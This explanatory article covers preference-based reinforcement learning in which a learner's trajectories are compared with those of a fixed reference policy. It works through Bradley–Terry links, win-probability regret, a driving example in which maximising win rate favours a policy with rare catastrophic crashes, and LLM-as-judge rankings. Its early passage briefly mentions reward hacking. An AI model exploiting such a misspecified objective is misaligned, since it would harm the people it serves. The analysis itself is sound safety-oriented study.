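# Learning from preferences against a fixed reference policy: the objective, its regret, and what the reference does for safety

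## The setting: episodes, policies and pairwise judgements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its behaviour by acting and observing what follows. In the standard version, each action earns a numerical reward, and the learner tries to maximise the total. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a judge compares two records of behaviour and picks the better one, and the learner receives only these choices instead of rewards. The judge may be a person, a trained reward model or a fixed rule. In the version that Shi, Liang and colleagues formalise in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), one record always comes from the same known policy, called the reference policy, and the other comes from the learner's latest attempt. The reference policy might be an approved controller, a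 pretrained model or a hand-written heuristic.

Researchers usually give up numerical rewards because nobody knows how to write them down. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, name autonomous driving, healthcare and robotics as fields where a reward function is missing or hard to design, and where a poorly designed one can lead to reward hacking, in which the learner scores well in ways its designers never wanted. Suppose a company operates an approved driving controller and has trained a second one that might replace it. A formula for good driving would have to weigh a minute saved against a hard brake, and both against the distance left to a cyclist. A safety engineer who watches two recorded drives over the same route can often pick the better one without such a formula.

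### Episodes, policies and regret

The mathematical frame is the episodic Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a number of steps H, and transition probabilities P. In the driving case, a state describes the car's position and speed and the traffic around it, and an action sets the steering, throttle and brake. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute drive has H = 6,000 steps. If the car takes action a in state s at step h, the next state is s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The learner does not know P at first. After H steps the episode ends, the car returns to the start state, and the next episode begins. The number of episodes is K.

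A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), which is the record of the drive. The same policy produces a different trajectory each time, because traffic varies and the policy itself may randomise. A comparison of two drives is therefore a noisy comparison of two policies, even if the judge never errs.

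The theory assumes that the judge's choices depend on a hidden trajectory reward R(τ), a single number for the whole drive. In the standard model, which Chen, Chi and colleagues set out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and R(τ) is the sum of these rewards. Shi and colleagues let R be any bounded function of the whole trajectory. This generality is useful for driving, because a passenger may forgive one hard brake but resent the fifth far more than five times as much. However, Chen, Zhong and colleagues point out that the best policy may then need memory. A car that has already braked hard four times should perhaps drive more gently than it would if only its current state mattered, so the theory has to allow policies that depend on the history of the episode.

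The value of a policy, V(π), is the expected hidden reward of a trajectory that it produces. Let V* be the value of the best policy. If the learner runs policy π_k in episode k, its ordinary regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = (V* − V(π₁)) + (V* − V(π₂)) + … + (V* − V(π_K)).

If the best controller is worth 10 and the learner runs controllers worth 6, 8, 9 and 9.5, the regret after four drives is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5. Regret grows when the learner tries worse controllers to gather information, and also when it settles too early on a mediocre one. The learner never sees R, so it cannot compute its regret, but people use regret to analyse the algorithm. We call this quantity reward regret to distinguish it from a second kind, introduced later, that is measured in chances of winning a comparison.

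An algorithm learns, in this sense, if its regret grows more slowly than K. If regret is proportional to √K, the average shortfall per episode falls as 1/√K. Chen, Chi and colleagues show that such a bound also applies to a single policy, because a policy picked at random from the K policies has an expected shortfall equal to the expected regret divided by K. For a process with S states and A actions, a regret of order √(SAH³K) means that about SAH³/ε² episodes suffice for a shortfall of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε quadruples the number of episodes.

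### From hidden reward to a judge's choice

A link between R and the judge's behaviour is still missing. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the judge prefers trajectory τ to trajectory τ′ with probability

P(τ beats τ′) = σ(R(τ) − R(τ′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The link function σ is the logistic curve here. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 (odds of about 2.7 to 1), and a difference of 4 gives 0.98 (about 55 to 1). The curve is symmetric, σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so swapping the two drives turns 0.73 into 0.27, and the order in which the judge sees them doesn't affect which one is favoured.

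Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, giving each competitor a "playing strength", and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Player i beats player j with probability γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j), where γ is strength, and the logarithm of strength corresponds to R. The judge can be pictured as perceiving each drive's reward plus a random error and picking the larger total. Errors from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail, give exactly the logistic link. Gaussian errors give the closely related Thurstone model. The analysis by Shi and colleagues covers both link functions, since it requires only that σ be known, symmetric and never decreasing, with a bounded slope.

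Assigning each trajectory a single score is a strong assumption. One hundred drives form 4,950 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has only 99 free parameters for all of them. The model also cannot represent cyclic preferences. A three-member panel that decides by majority, with one member who cares most about speed, one about comfort and one about courtesy, can prefer drive A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores reproduces these preferences, as Fang and colleagues note for rock–paper–scissors.

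Cycles can also arise among policies when the individual trajectories are consistently ordered. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* for a judge who always picks the drive with the higher reward. For example, one controller might produce drives with rewards of 2, 4 or 9 with equal chance, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings. Whether a controller wins more often than it loses therefore depends on its opponent.

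### Differences without levels

If one drive has hidden reward 3 and another has 2, the judge prefers the first with probability 0.73. The probability would be the same if the rewards were 103 and 102, or −7 and −8, because a constant added to every trajectory's reward cancels in the subtraction. Comparisons therefore give information only about differences in reward, not about its level. However many paired judgements the driving company collects, it cannot tell from them whether both controllers drive superbly or both are dangerous and one is slightly less so.

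*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with Bradley–Terry noise of known strength, infinitely many comparisons of complete trajectories determine the rewards of all trajectories that can occur, up to one common constant. More data cannot determine this constant. Statisticians usually set it by convention, for instance by giving one competitor a score of zero, and a fixed reference policy is an obvious candidate for that competitor.

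The unknown constant in the reward doesn't affect reward regret either, since it cancels in V* − V(π). But it does prevent some familiar algorithms from working. Q-learning, for example, estimates how much total reward will follow from each action in each state, and Xu and colleagues observe that no unbiased estimate of such a quantity exists when any offset in the reward leads to the same preferences. Methods for this setting have to use comparisons of whole trajectories or policies instead.

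The judge's mistakes help reveal the size of the reward difference between two drives. If a judge prefers drive A to drive B in 73 of 100 showings, inverting the logistic curve gives a difference of about 1. A judge who never errs would prefer A in all 100, whether the difference were 0.01 or 50. Skalse and colleagues note that, in general, comparisons with this kind of noise carry information about sizes, while noiseless ones carry information only about order. They add that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If real judges err according to some other curve, the recovered sizes will be wrong, and the error may not be detectable from the data.

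A more basic worry is that the labels may not reflect reward at all. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as an attention factor times the reward difference, plus a default, which is a lean towards one option regardless of its merits. The earlier figure of 73 per cent corresponds to log-odds of 1. This could come from a reward difference of 1 with full attention, a difference of 2 with half the attention, or no difference and a default of 1. It could even come from a reward difference of −1 with full attention and a default of 2, in which case the judge usually picks the worse drive. For any candidate rewards, some set of defaults matches the observed frequencies, so neither a larger model nor more labels of the same kind can settle which explanation is right. The regret theory avoids the problem by assuming an ideal judge who responds only to the reward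 difference, through a known σ.

### Exploration and optimism

A learner that always runs the policy with the best record so far can get stuck. An unlucky early drive may make a good manoeuvre look bad, and since the learner never tries it again, no later evidence corrects the mistake. If the learner keeps experimenting instead, it keeps producing bad drives. The standard solution is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting on the most favourable model that the data still allow. Chen, Chi and colleagues trace this idea to Lai and Robbins in 1985.

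The idea is easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state, one decision per round and a visible, noisy reward. The upper confidence bound algorithm scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 log(T²/δ)/N), where T is the total number of rounds, N is the number of times the learner has tried the option, and δ is a small tolerated chance of error. The learner then picks the option with the highest score. With T = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and noise of variance 1, a lane-change routine with an average of 0.60 over 100 trials scores 0.60 + 0.57 = 1.17. A second routine with an average of 0.50 over four trials scores 0.50 + 2.84 = 3.34, so the learner tries the second one. If its average stays at 0.50, its score drops below 1.17 after 73 trials in total, and the learner goes back to the first routine.

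With high probability, every option's score is above its true value. The chosen option has the highest score, so its score is at least the true value of the best option. The loss in that round is therefore at most the amount by which the learner overestimated its choice, and each further trial of that option shrinks this amount, which keeps regret low. For A options and T rounds, the expected regret is at most 8√(AT log(T²/δ)). The constants in this bound are large. With two options and δ = 0.1, the bound is above 1 per round at a thousand rounds, which is uninformative when average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and about 0.06 per round at a million.

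In an episodic process, a confidence set replaces the bonus. The set contains the models of rewards and dynamics that are consistent with the data, and it is built to include the true model with high probability. The learner runs the policy that does best under the most favourable model in the set. Preference comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, however, so adding a constant to a model's rewards can make it look more favourable. Shi and colleagues therefore apply the optimism to the probability that the judge prefers the learner's trajectory to the reference policy's, which adding a constant does not change.

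Optimism leads the learner to try what it knows least about. For example, a driving controller may turn left across oncoming traffic because it has rarely done so and no drive has yet shown that it does this badly.

### Where the problem comes from

Learning from comparisons alone took its present form in work on search engines. Clicks are a poor absolute measure of quality, since people click on higher results regardless of relevance, but clicks on two interleaved rankings can show which one users prefer. Yue and Joachims built a learning problem on this in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009), with a utility that the learner never observes, a link function, and a regret that counts both of the options compared. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, treated the case of K separate options and reached a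 regret of order (K/ε) log T, where ε is the best option's winning margin over the runner-up. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues extended the idea to multi-step behaviour in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), with what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for that setting. The guarantee was asymptotic, so it gave little indication of how many episodes are enough. Xu and colleagues supplied the first finite-time analysis a year later. They showed that, with a simulator and suitably consistent preferences between policies, about H²SA/ε² comparisons identify a policy within ε of the best, but they did not bound the regret along the way. Chen, Zhong and colleagues then proved regret of order √K for much richer classes of models. Their learner chooses both policies in every episode and its regret counts both, whereas in the setting of Shi and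 colleagues the learner chooses only one and the other is the reference policy.

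## Why one side of every comparison is a fixed reference policy

Chen, Zhong and colleagues let the learner choose both policies in every episode, whereas Shi and colleagues always use the reference policy, π₀, as the second policy. The two-policy protocol is still in use. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) have the learner run two policies from the same start state to get a single binary label. Fixing one side is therefore a design decision, and it changes how regret has to be defined.

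### Regret on both sides or on one

Let T(π, π′) be the probability that the judge prefers a trajectory of π to a trajectory of π′. If the learner runs π_k and π′_k in episode k, Chen, Zhong and colleagues charge it

[T(π*, π_k) − ½] + [T(π*, π′_k) − ½],

where π* is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. If the best driving controller would win 60 per cent of comparisons against one of the chosen controllers and 55 per cent against the other, the episode adds 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 to the regret.

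This definition needs an unbeaten policy to exist. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), points out that one always exists if policies may randomise, even when preferences run in cycles. In the earlier cycle of three controllers, for example, a controller that picks one of the three at random before each drive wins exactly half of its comparisons against each of them.

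Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), the algorithm of Chen, Zhong and colleagues, chooses both of the policies being compared. In each episode it does the following.

1. It fits a preference function and a model of the transitions to all past data by least squares, and builds a confidence set around each.
2. It keeps every policy that might still be unbeaten, meaning that its estimated win probability plus an allowance for uncertainty is at least ½ against every possible rival.
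3. From the policies it has kept, it runs the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

With high probability, π* is among the policies kept, so the algorithm is no more uncertain about how π* compares with either chosen policy than about how the two chosen policies compare with each other. The uncertainty about the chosen pair limits the episode's regret, and running both policies reduces that uncertainty. If the dynamics are linear in d_P known features and the preferences are linear in d_T known features, the regret is at most of order d_P√(HK) + d_T√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen, Zhong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on K or on the numbers of features.

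Suppose that π₀ always takes the second place. Every episode then adds T(π*, π₀) − ½ to the two-sided regret, whatever the learner does. If the best controller would beat the approved one in 70 per cent of comparisons, this term adds 0.2 per episode, or 200 over a thousand episodes, even if the learner runs the best controller from the start. Unless the best policy only ties with the reference, two-sided regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, and no algorithm can count as learning by this measure.

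The same difficulty arises in dueling bandits, the one-step version of the problem. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, wanted to keep one side fixed because they did not know how to analyse a contest between two adaptive players. But their regret counted both options, so their algorithm, Doubler, divides time into epochs that double in length and resets the fixed side at the start of each one to imitate what the adaptive side played in the previous epoch. *Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes a variant that fixes one side at the best option identified so far. If the algorithm has not identified one and fixes that side at random, the expected regret is linear in the length of the epoch.

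Shi and colleagues keep the opponent fixed and change the regret instead. Their win-probability regret adds up the gap between the best achievable win probability against π₀ and that of the policy the learner ran, and doesn't count the reference's own run. This is a reasonable way to judge algorithms, since the learner has no control over π₀. But if the company carries real passengers on the reference drives, those passengers get the older service for as long as learning goes on, and this one-sided regret leaves that out.

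### A zero point for hidden rewards

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a common opponent provides a useful baseline. Wang, Liu and Jin turn this into a general method that lets algorithms designed for numerical rewards work with preferences. A random policy first produces one trajectory τ₀, which stays fixed throughout. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then runs as usual and queries an interface whenever it needs the reward of a trajectory τ.

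The interface keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the judge's answers so far. If they all give nearly the same value for R(τ) − R(τ₀), it returns that value without consulting the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface converts the share that τ wins into a reward difference by inverting the link function. It then adds this result to its record and discards the reward functions that fit the record badly.

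For example, suppose one drive beats τ₀ in 88 of 100 comparisons and another beats it in 27. With the logistic link, their rewards relative to τ₀ are about 2 and −1. The first drive's reward is therefore about 3 higher than the second's, although nobody has compared the two directly.

Wang, Liu and Jin prove that this method needs no more episodes than the underlying reward-based algorithm, if that algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards. The number of questions to the judge depends on the accuracy required and on how complicated the reward function may be, but not on the number of episodes. They also show that it can be impossible to tell which policy is best if the judge's link function is unknown, or so flat in places that different reward gaps give the same probability.

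The repeated comparisons are the least realistic part, because a safety engineer who watches the same two recordings a hundred times will mostly repeat the first answer. Wang, Liu and Jin similarly think it unlikely, in an extension to rankings, that one person would rank several copies of the same item independently. Shi and colleagues' protocol avoids this problem because both policies make a fresh run in each episode.

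Wang, Liu and Jin also give a more specialised algorithm, P-OMLE, which needs fewer questions when the judge compares whole trajectories. It again compares every new trajectory with a single τ₀, this time from an arbitrary policy. In each round it chooses the policy and plausible model that maximise V(π) − R(τ₀). Because R(τ₀) is subtracted, adding a constant to every reward no longer raises this quantity. The regret in their theorem is reward regret, and only the learner's policy contributes to it.

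A zero point is convenient but not necessary. PbOP doesn't use one, because it estimates the probability of winning for each pair directly and never needs a reward for a single trajectory. The zero point can also be a bad trajectory. If the reference is a random driving policy, τ₀ may well be a crash, and a new drive that scores 2 higher than the crash may still be unsafe.

### One policy to score

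Chen, Zhong and colleagues write that with feedback on pairs "we cannot directly evaluate a single policy". PbOP has to check each candidate against every rival and then search over pairs. A thousand candidate controllers form 499,500 pairs. If the opponent is always π₀, the learner computes one score for each of the thousand candidates and runs the policy with the highest optimistic score. Shi and colleagues give this as the advantage of their protocol over the two-policy one.

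Despite this saving, the learner still has to find the policy with the highest optimistic score, which is hard because a realistic class of policies is far too large to list. Shi and colleagues assume an optimisation routine that does this. They note that the fitting problems can be solved efficiently in the linear case, but that more general models may require approximations.

A learner can avoid searching over pairs of policies even when its opponent changes. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) estimate the reward from past labels, add random noise to the estimate, and use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy under the noisy estimate. The judge then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. Their regret averages the reward shortfalls of the two policies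 and still grows only as √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Including the opponent's shortfall does little harm because each policy appears once as the new policy and once as the opponent, so the opponent improves as the learner does. Simpler computation is therefore a reason to prefer a fixed reference to PbOP, but not to every protocol with a changing opponent.

### A standard that does not move

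A fixed reference policy makes win rates from different dates comparable. If a driving controller wins 60 per cent of its comparisons against the same opponent in both March and June, the company can conclude that it has not improved. A steadily improving controller might also win 60 per cent each time if its opponent were last week's version of itself. Once it stopped improving, it would win 50 per cent, whether it drove well or badly.

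Regret has the same problem. Suppose the best drive is worth 3, the learner's drive is worth 2, and the link is logistic. Against an opponent worth 0, the win probabilities are 0.95 and 0.88, so the learner's shortfall is 0.07. Against an opponent worth 2, they are 0.73 and 0.50, so the same reward gap of 1 produces a shortfall of 0.23. If the opponent changes, regret adds up shortfalls measured on different scales.

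However, a reference policy that is good for measuring progress may be poor for training. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for language models, where a trajectory is a response to a prompt and R_max is the range of possible rewards. If the second response always comes from a weak model, such as the initial one, the learner's response wins almost every time even when it is far from the best, and the label gives little information about how to improve it. The paper's method therefore fixes the opponent, the policy that generates the second response, for an interval, measures win-probability regret against it, and then replaces it with the policy learned in that interval. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) similarly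 replaces the opponent with the learner's current policy after a set number of rounds.

These compromises suggest that a permanently fixed opponent is hard to justify by speed of learning alone. A company could train against a changing opponent and set aside some comparisons with π₀ to track progress. Even then, earlier and later results are comparable only if the judge and the roads stay the same. Shi and colleagues assume that the ideal judge and the transition probabilities don't change, but a company would have to check this.

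### The deployer's question

The company with an approved controller, π₀, wants to know whether the new one is better. It cannot learn this directly by comparing two experimental controllers. It could infer the answer from those comparisons using a reward model that also covers π₀, but the inference would only be as good as the model. When π₀ is one side of every comparison, each label is direct evidence about whether the new controller is better than π₀. This seems the best reason to fix one side when an approved policy already exists.

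The labels from training are still not a fair test of the final controller, because the learner changes its policy during training. If it wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, early versions may have caused most of the losses, or a lucky middle version may have produced many of the wins. To test the final controller, the company would have to freeze it and run new comparisons. If it then won 60 of 100, the usual 95 per cent interval would run from just over 50 to just under 70 per cent, which barely rules out a tie.

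### One trusted run out of two

A thousand labels require two thousand drives, because each label compares two. In the two-policy protocol, experimental controllers may make all of them, and PbOP picks the pair of policies whose comparison is most uncertain. With a fixed reference, the approved controller makes half of the drives. If an experimental controller crashed once in 500 drives and the approved one never did, the expected number of crashes would fall from four to two. The company might also reuse recorded reference drives, since π₀ does not change and its runs do not depend on the learner's.

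This reduces the number of risky drives per label but does not make any of those drives safer, because the approved controller drives in its own run and cannot brake for the learner in the other. The total number of risky drives falls by the same proportion only if both protocols need equally many labels, which they may not if the reference is weak. The algorithm of Shi and colleagues also uses less information, because it updates its transition model only from the learner's runs, whereas PbOP uses both trajectories.

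The mathematics also does not require the reference policy to be trustworthy. In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) compare the learner's trajectories with those of a fixed policy, which they call the baseline. They describe each trajectory by a list of features, which for a drive might include total braking and time spent close to other cars. In every direction of this feature space, the squared difference between the two trajectories must on average be at least a fixed fraction of the squared size of the baseline's own features. This ensures that comparisons provide enough information about the reward. The condition is statistical and does not involve reward or harm, so a reckless baseline could meet it.

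### Five roles for a reference policy

A reference policy can have five roles, and the word "reference" can obscure the differences between them. The language-model methods of Chen, Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues train the learner against an opponent that is replaced at intervals, and also penalize the learner for moving far from the original model, which the papers call the reference.

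- As the opponent, it produces the trajectory that the judge compares with the learner's.
- As the zero point, it marks the level from which the objective counts gains and losses.
- As the minimum standard, it sets a level of performance below which the learner must not fall.
- As the fallback, it runs in place of a proposed policy that nobody can yet show to be acceptable.
- As the anchor, it defines the behaviour that the learner must stay close to.

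In Shi and colleagues' protocol, π₀ is the opponent and the zero point, but has none of the other three roles. They name "a safe/approved policy" as one possible reference, but its safety is an assumption. Their regret bounds hold whether or not π₀ is safe, so the company has to justify that assumption by other means.

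## The learning objective: the chance of beating the reference

In the protocol of Shi and colleagues, the learner's objective is the probability that a trajectory τ of its policy π beats an independent trajectory τ₀ of the reference policy π₀:

L(π) = E[σ(R(τ) − R(τ₀))].

The expectation E averages the judge's chance of preferring the learner's drive over all the pairs of drives that the two controllers might produce. If L* is the highest win probability that any policy can reach, the win-probability regret after K episodes is

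Regret(K) = (L* − L(π₁)) + (L* − L(π₂)) + … + (L* − L(π_K)).

For example, if the best controller would win 70 per cent of its comparisons and the learner runs controllers that would win 40, 55 and 65 per cent, the regret after three episodes is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50.

A company can estimate L for a frozen controller by counting wins, but it would have to assume a link function to recover expected reward from the same labels.

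Because the two runs are independent, differences in traffic can affect which controller wins. Suppose that heavy traffic lowers any drive's reward by 10, that half of all drives meet it, and that a new controller always scores 1 more than the approved one would in the same traffic. With the logistic link, the new controller would win 73 per cent of comparisons if both faced the same traffic. With independent traffic it wins 62 per cent, because only the new controller meets heavy traffic in a quarter of the comparisons, and only the approved one does in another quarter. A win rate close to one half can therefore mean either that the controllers are similar or that driving conditions vary more than the controllers do.

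### Why the reference scores one half

Suppose the learner runs π₀ itself. Then τ and τ₀ are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the average unchanged:

L(π₀) = E[σ(R(τ) − R(τ₀))] = E[σ(R(τ₀) − R(τ))].

Because the link is symmetric, the right-hand side equals 1 − L(π₀), so L(π₀) = ½. This holds for any reference policy.

The learner is free to choose π₀, so L* is at least ½. L* − ½ is the most any policy can gain over the reference by this measure, and a company that kept running π₀ would add that much regret in each episode. If L* is ½, no policy beats the reference more than half the time and running π₀ has zero regret, though another policy may still have a higher expected reward.

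Regret is measured from L*, not from ½. If L* is 0.70, an episode at 0.45 adds 0.25 to the sum, but the sum doesn't show that the company ran a controller worse than the one it had already approved.

### A policy that wins more often and does far more harm

Let the reference always score 0. Policy A always scores 1, so its drives are slightly better. Policy B scores 4 on 80 per cent of its drives and −1,000, a terrible crash, on the other 20 per cent. With the logistic link,

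L(A) = σ(1) = 0.731

L(B) = 0.8 × σ(4) + 0.2 × σ(−1,000) = 0.8 × 0.982 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.786.

A's expected reward is 1, and B's is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −196.8. A learner that maximises L still picks B.

If these are the only alternatives to the reference, a learner that runs B in every episode has no win-probability regret, but its reward regret grows by 197.8 per episode. A learner that always runs A has no reward regret, but its win-probability regret reaches about 55 after a thousand episodes. Shi and colleagues prove bounds on win-probability regret, so by their measure the learner that runs B is the successful one.

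This happens because the link function cannot go below 0. A crash can at most turn a likely win into a certain loss, so a disaster with probability p lowers the win probability by at most p, however bad it is. If the crash were worth −5 instead of −1,000, L(B) would rise by only 0.001. B scores higher than A until it crashes on more than a quarter of its drives.

Rarer disasters cause the same problem. For example, a controller that scores 1.001 on ordinary drives and −1,000,000 on one drive in 10,000 has an expected reward of about −99. Its win probability is still slightly higher than A's, because the improvement of 0.001 on every ordinary drive adds about 0.0002 to L, while the disasters subtract only about 0.0001. This case is more worrying for an approved driving controller, whose remaining failures are rare and severe.

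### When the two orders agree

Expected reward and win probability would rank policies identically if the link were a straight line. Suppose σ(x) = ½ + cx for every reward difference that can occur. Then

L(π) = ½ + c(V(π) − V(π₀)),

and win-probability regret is just c times reward regret. However, a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so if reward differences run from −1,000 to 1,000, the slope c can be at most 1/2,000. With that slope, A would win 50.05 per cent of its comparisons and B 40.16 per cent. This is the right order, but it would take almost four million comparisons to tell A from the reference with the usual 95 per cent confidence. In any case the link describes how the judge behaves, and the company cannot choose it.

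The logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, where its slope is ¼. A reward difference of 0.5 gives a win probability of 0.622, compared with 0.625 on the straight line. So L is a good substitute for expected reward if every drive by every candidate has a reward within about half a unit of the reference's, a condition that a crash breaks.

The orders also agree when outcomes are deterministic. A policy that always earns reward r has win probability E[σ(r − R(τ₀))], which never falls as r rises, even if the reference's rewards vary. More generally, if one policy is at least as likely as another to exceed any given reward, L does not rank it lower. Neither A nor B meets this condition relative to the other, because B is more likely to score above 2 and A is more likely to score above −10.

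The deterministic case helps explain why some work on language models treats the choice of opponent as harmless. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that under the Bradley–Terry model, the same language model has the highest win rate against every opponent. An unrestricted language model can put all of its probability on the best response to each prompt, and that response has the highest chance of beating any other response. A driving controller can't put all of its probability on the best trajectory, because it chooses actions and the traffic determines the rest of the trajectory.

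*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which such a restriction makes the two orders differ even though Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Three responses have rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy may give the response worth 2.20 only if it gives the response worth 0 twice as often. The mixture of these two has an expected reward of 0.73, higher than the 0.69 from always giving the middle response. But the middle response wins 50 of every 99 comparisons against the mixture. If the mixture were the reference policy, a learner that maximised L would replace it with a policy of lower expected reward.

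### A different opponent can change the best policy

When the reference always scores the same, L is the expected value of an S-shaped function of the learner's reward. The curve is steepest at the reference's score and flattens on both sides. A steady controller that always scores 2 and a variable one that scores 0 or 4 with equal chance both have an expected reward of 2, but their win probabilities depend on the reference's score.

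| Reference always scores | Steady controller wins | Variable controller wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.741 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.259 |

Against the weak reference, the steady controller is better because it wins most comparisons and has little to gain from a higher score. Against the strong reference, the variable controller is better because only an unusually good drive has much chance of winning. A strong reference can therefore encourage risk-taking. While all of a learner's controllers are clearly worse than the approved one, L ranks the more variable ones higher among those with equal expected reward.

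The opponent can also matter when no controller is stronger than another on average, as in the earlier cycle of three controllers. The controllers are X (with a reward of 2, 4 or 9), Y (1, 6 or 8) and Z (3, 5 or 7). These numbers come from a classic dice puzzle, and Munos and colleagues use them too. If the link is almost a step, so that the judge nearly always picks the drive with the higher reward, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9.

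If X is the reference, the best of the three is Z. If Z is the reference, the best is Y, and if Y is the reference, the best is X. A company that started with X and replaced its reference with the winner each time would promote Z, then Y, then X, returning to X after three successful trials. The expected reward would stay at 5 throughout. The cycle is weaker but still present with the ordinary logistic link, which gives win probabilities of 0.503, 0.530 and 0.530, so it does not require a near-perfect judge.

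One response is to stop singling out an opponent. Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose worst win probability against any rival is as high as possible:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a policy and try to beat the other. It is also known as a von Neumann winner. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) call it a minimax winner, a term from voting theory, and base an algorithm called Self-Play Preference Optimization on it. With the step link, the winner among X, Y and Z is the random mixture of the three described earlier.

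A Nash winner wins at least half of its comparisons against every policy, including π₀, so its L is at least ½. But its L may be well below L*. If the reference is Z, the random mixture wins half the time and Y wins 5/9 of the time. A company that only wants to replace Z would give up that margin by choosing the mixture, in exchange for protection against opponents it may never meet.

However, the Nash criterion does not prevent disasters. In the earlier gamble, B beats the reference in 79 per cent of comparisons and beats A in 76 per cent, so B is also the Nash winner. The judge's win probability is bounded, so it does not reflect the size of the crash, whichever opponent is used.

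### Evidence from ranking language models

Some widely used benchmarks rank language models by almost exactly this objective, with responses in place of trajectories. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, each model answers a fixed set of prompts, a judge model compares its answers with those of one fixed opponent, and models are ranked by their share of wins. The main difference from the driving protocol is that both models answer the same prompt, as if two controllers had faced the same traffic.

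Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether model rankings depend on the choice of opponent. GPT-4-Turbo compared every pair of 20 models on AlpacaEval, in both orders of presentation. Using each model in turn as the fixed opponent gave 20 rankings. Only 20 per cent of the models had the same rank in all 20. On average, 61 per cent of the models had the same rank in two given rankings.

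The instability may be smaller than those figures suggest, since two neighbours that swap places both count as having moved, and some swaps between close models are probably noise. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates, only smaller departures from a single scale. For instance, GPT-4-Turbo won 50 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus. If one score per model explained every win rate, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 per cent.

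Xu and colleagues attribute the unstable rankings to inconsistent judging. On single prompts, for selected sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle in 4 to 8 per cent of cases, compared with 21 to 23 per cent for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. This was partly because both judges were sensitive to which answer came first. But a consistent judge could also produce unstable rankings. In the earlier example of a panel of three, each judge was consistent but their combined votes formed a cycle. The same can happen when one judge's preferences are combined across three prompts, so models with different strengths are enough to make a ranking depend on the opponent.

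As a remedy, Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They then checked the ranking against that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. With a correction for answer length, τ rose from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, the rankings therefore disagreed on 13 of 190 pairs instead of 17, which is a modest improvement for many more comparisons.

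*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of which fixed opponent, or "anchor", is best. It compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Five judge models each assessed every pair on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons. Each model served as the anchor in turn, and the study measured an anchor's quality by how closely the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs.

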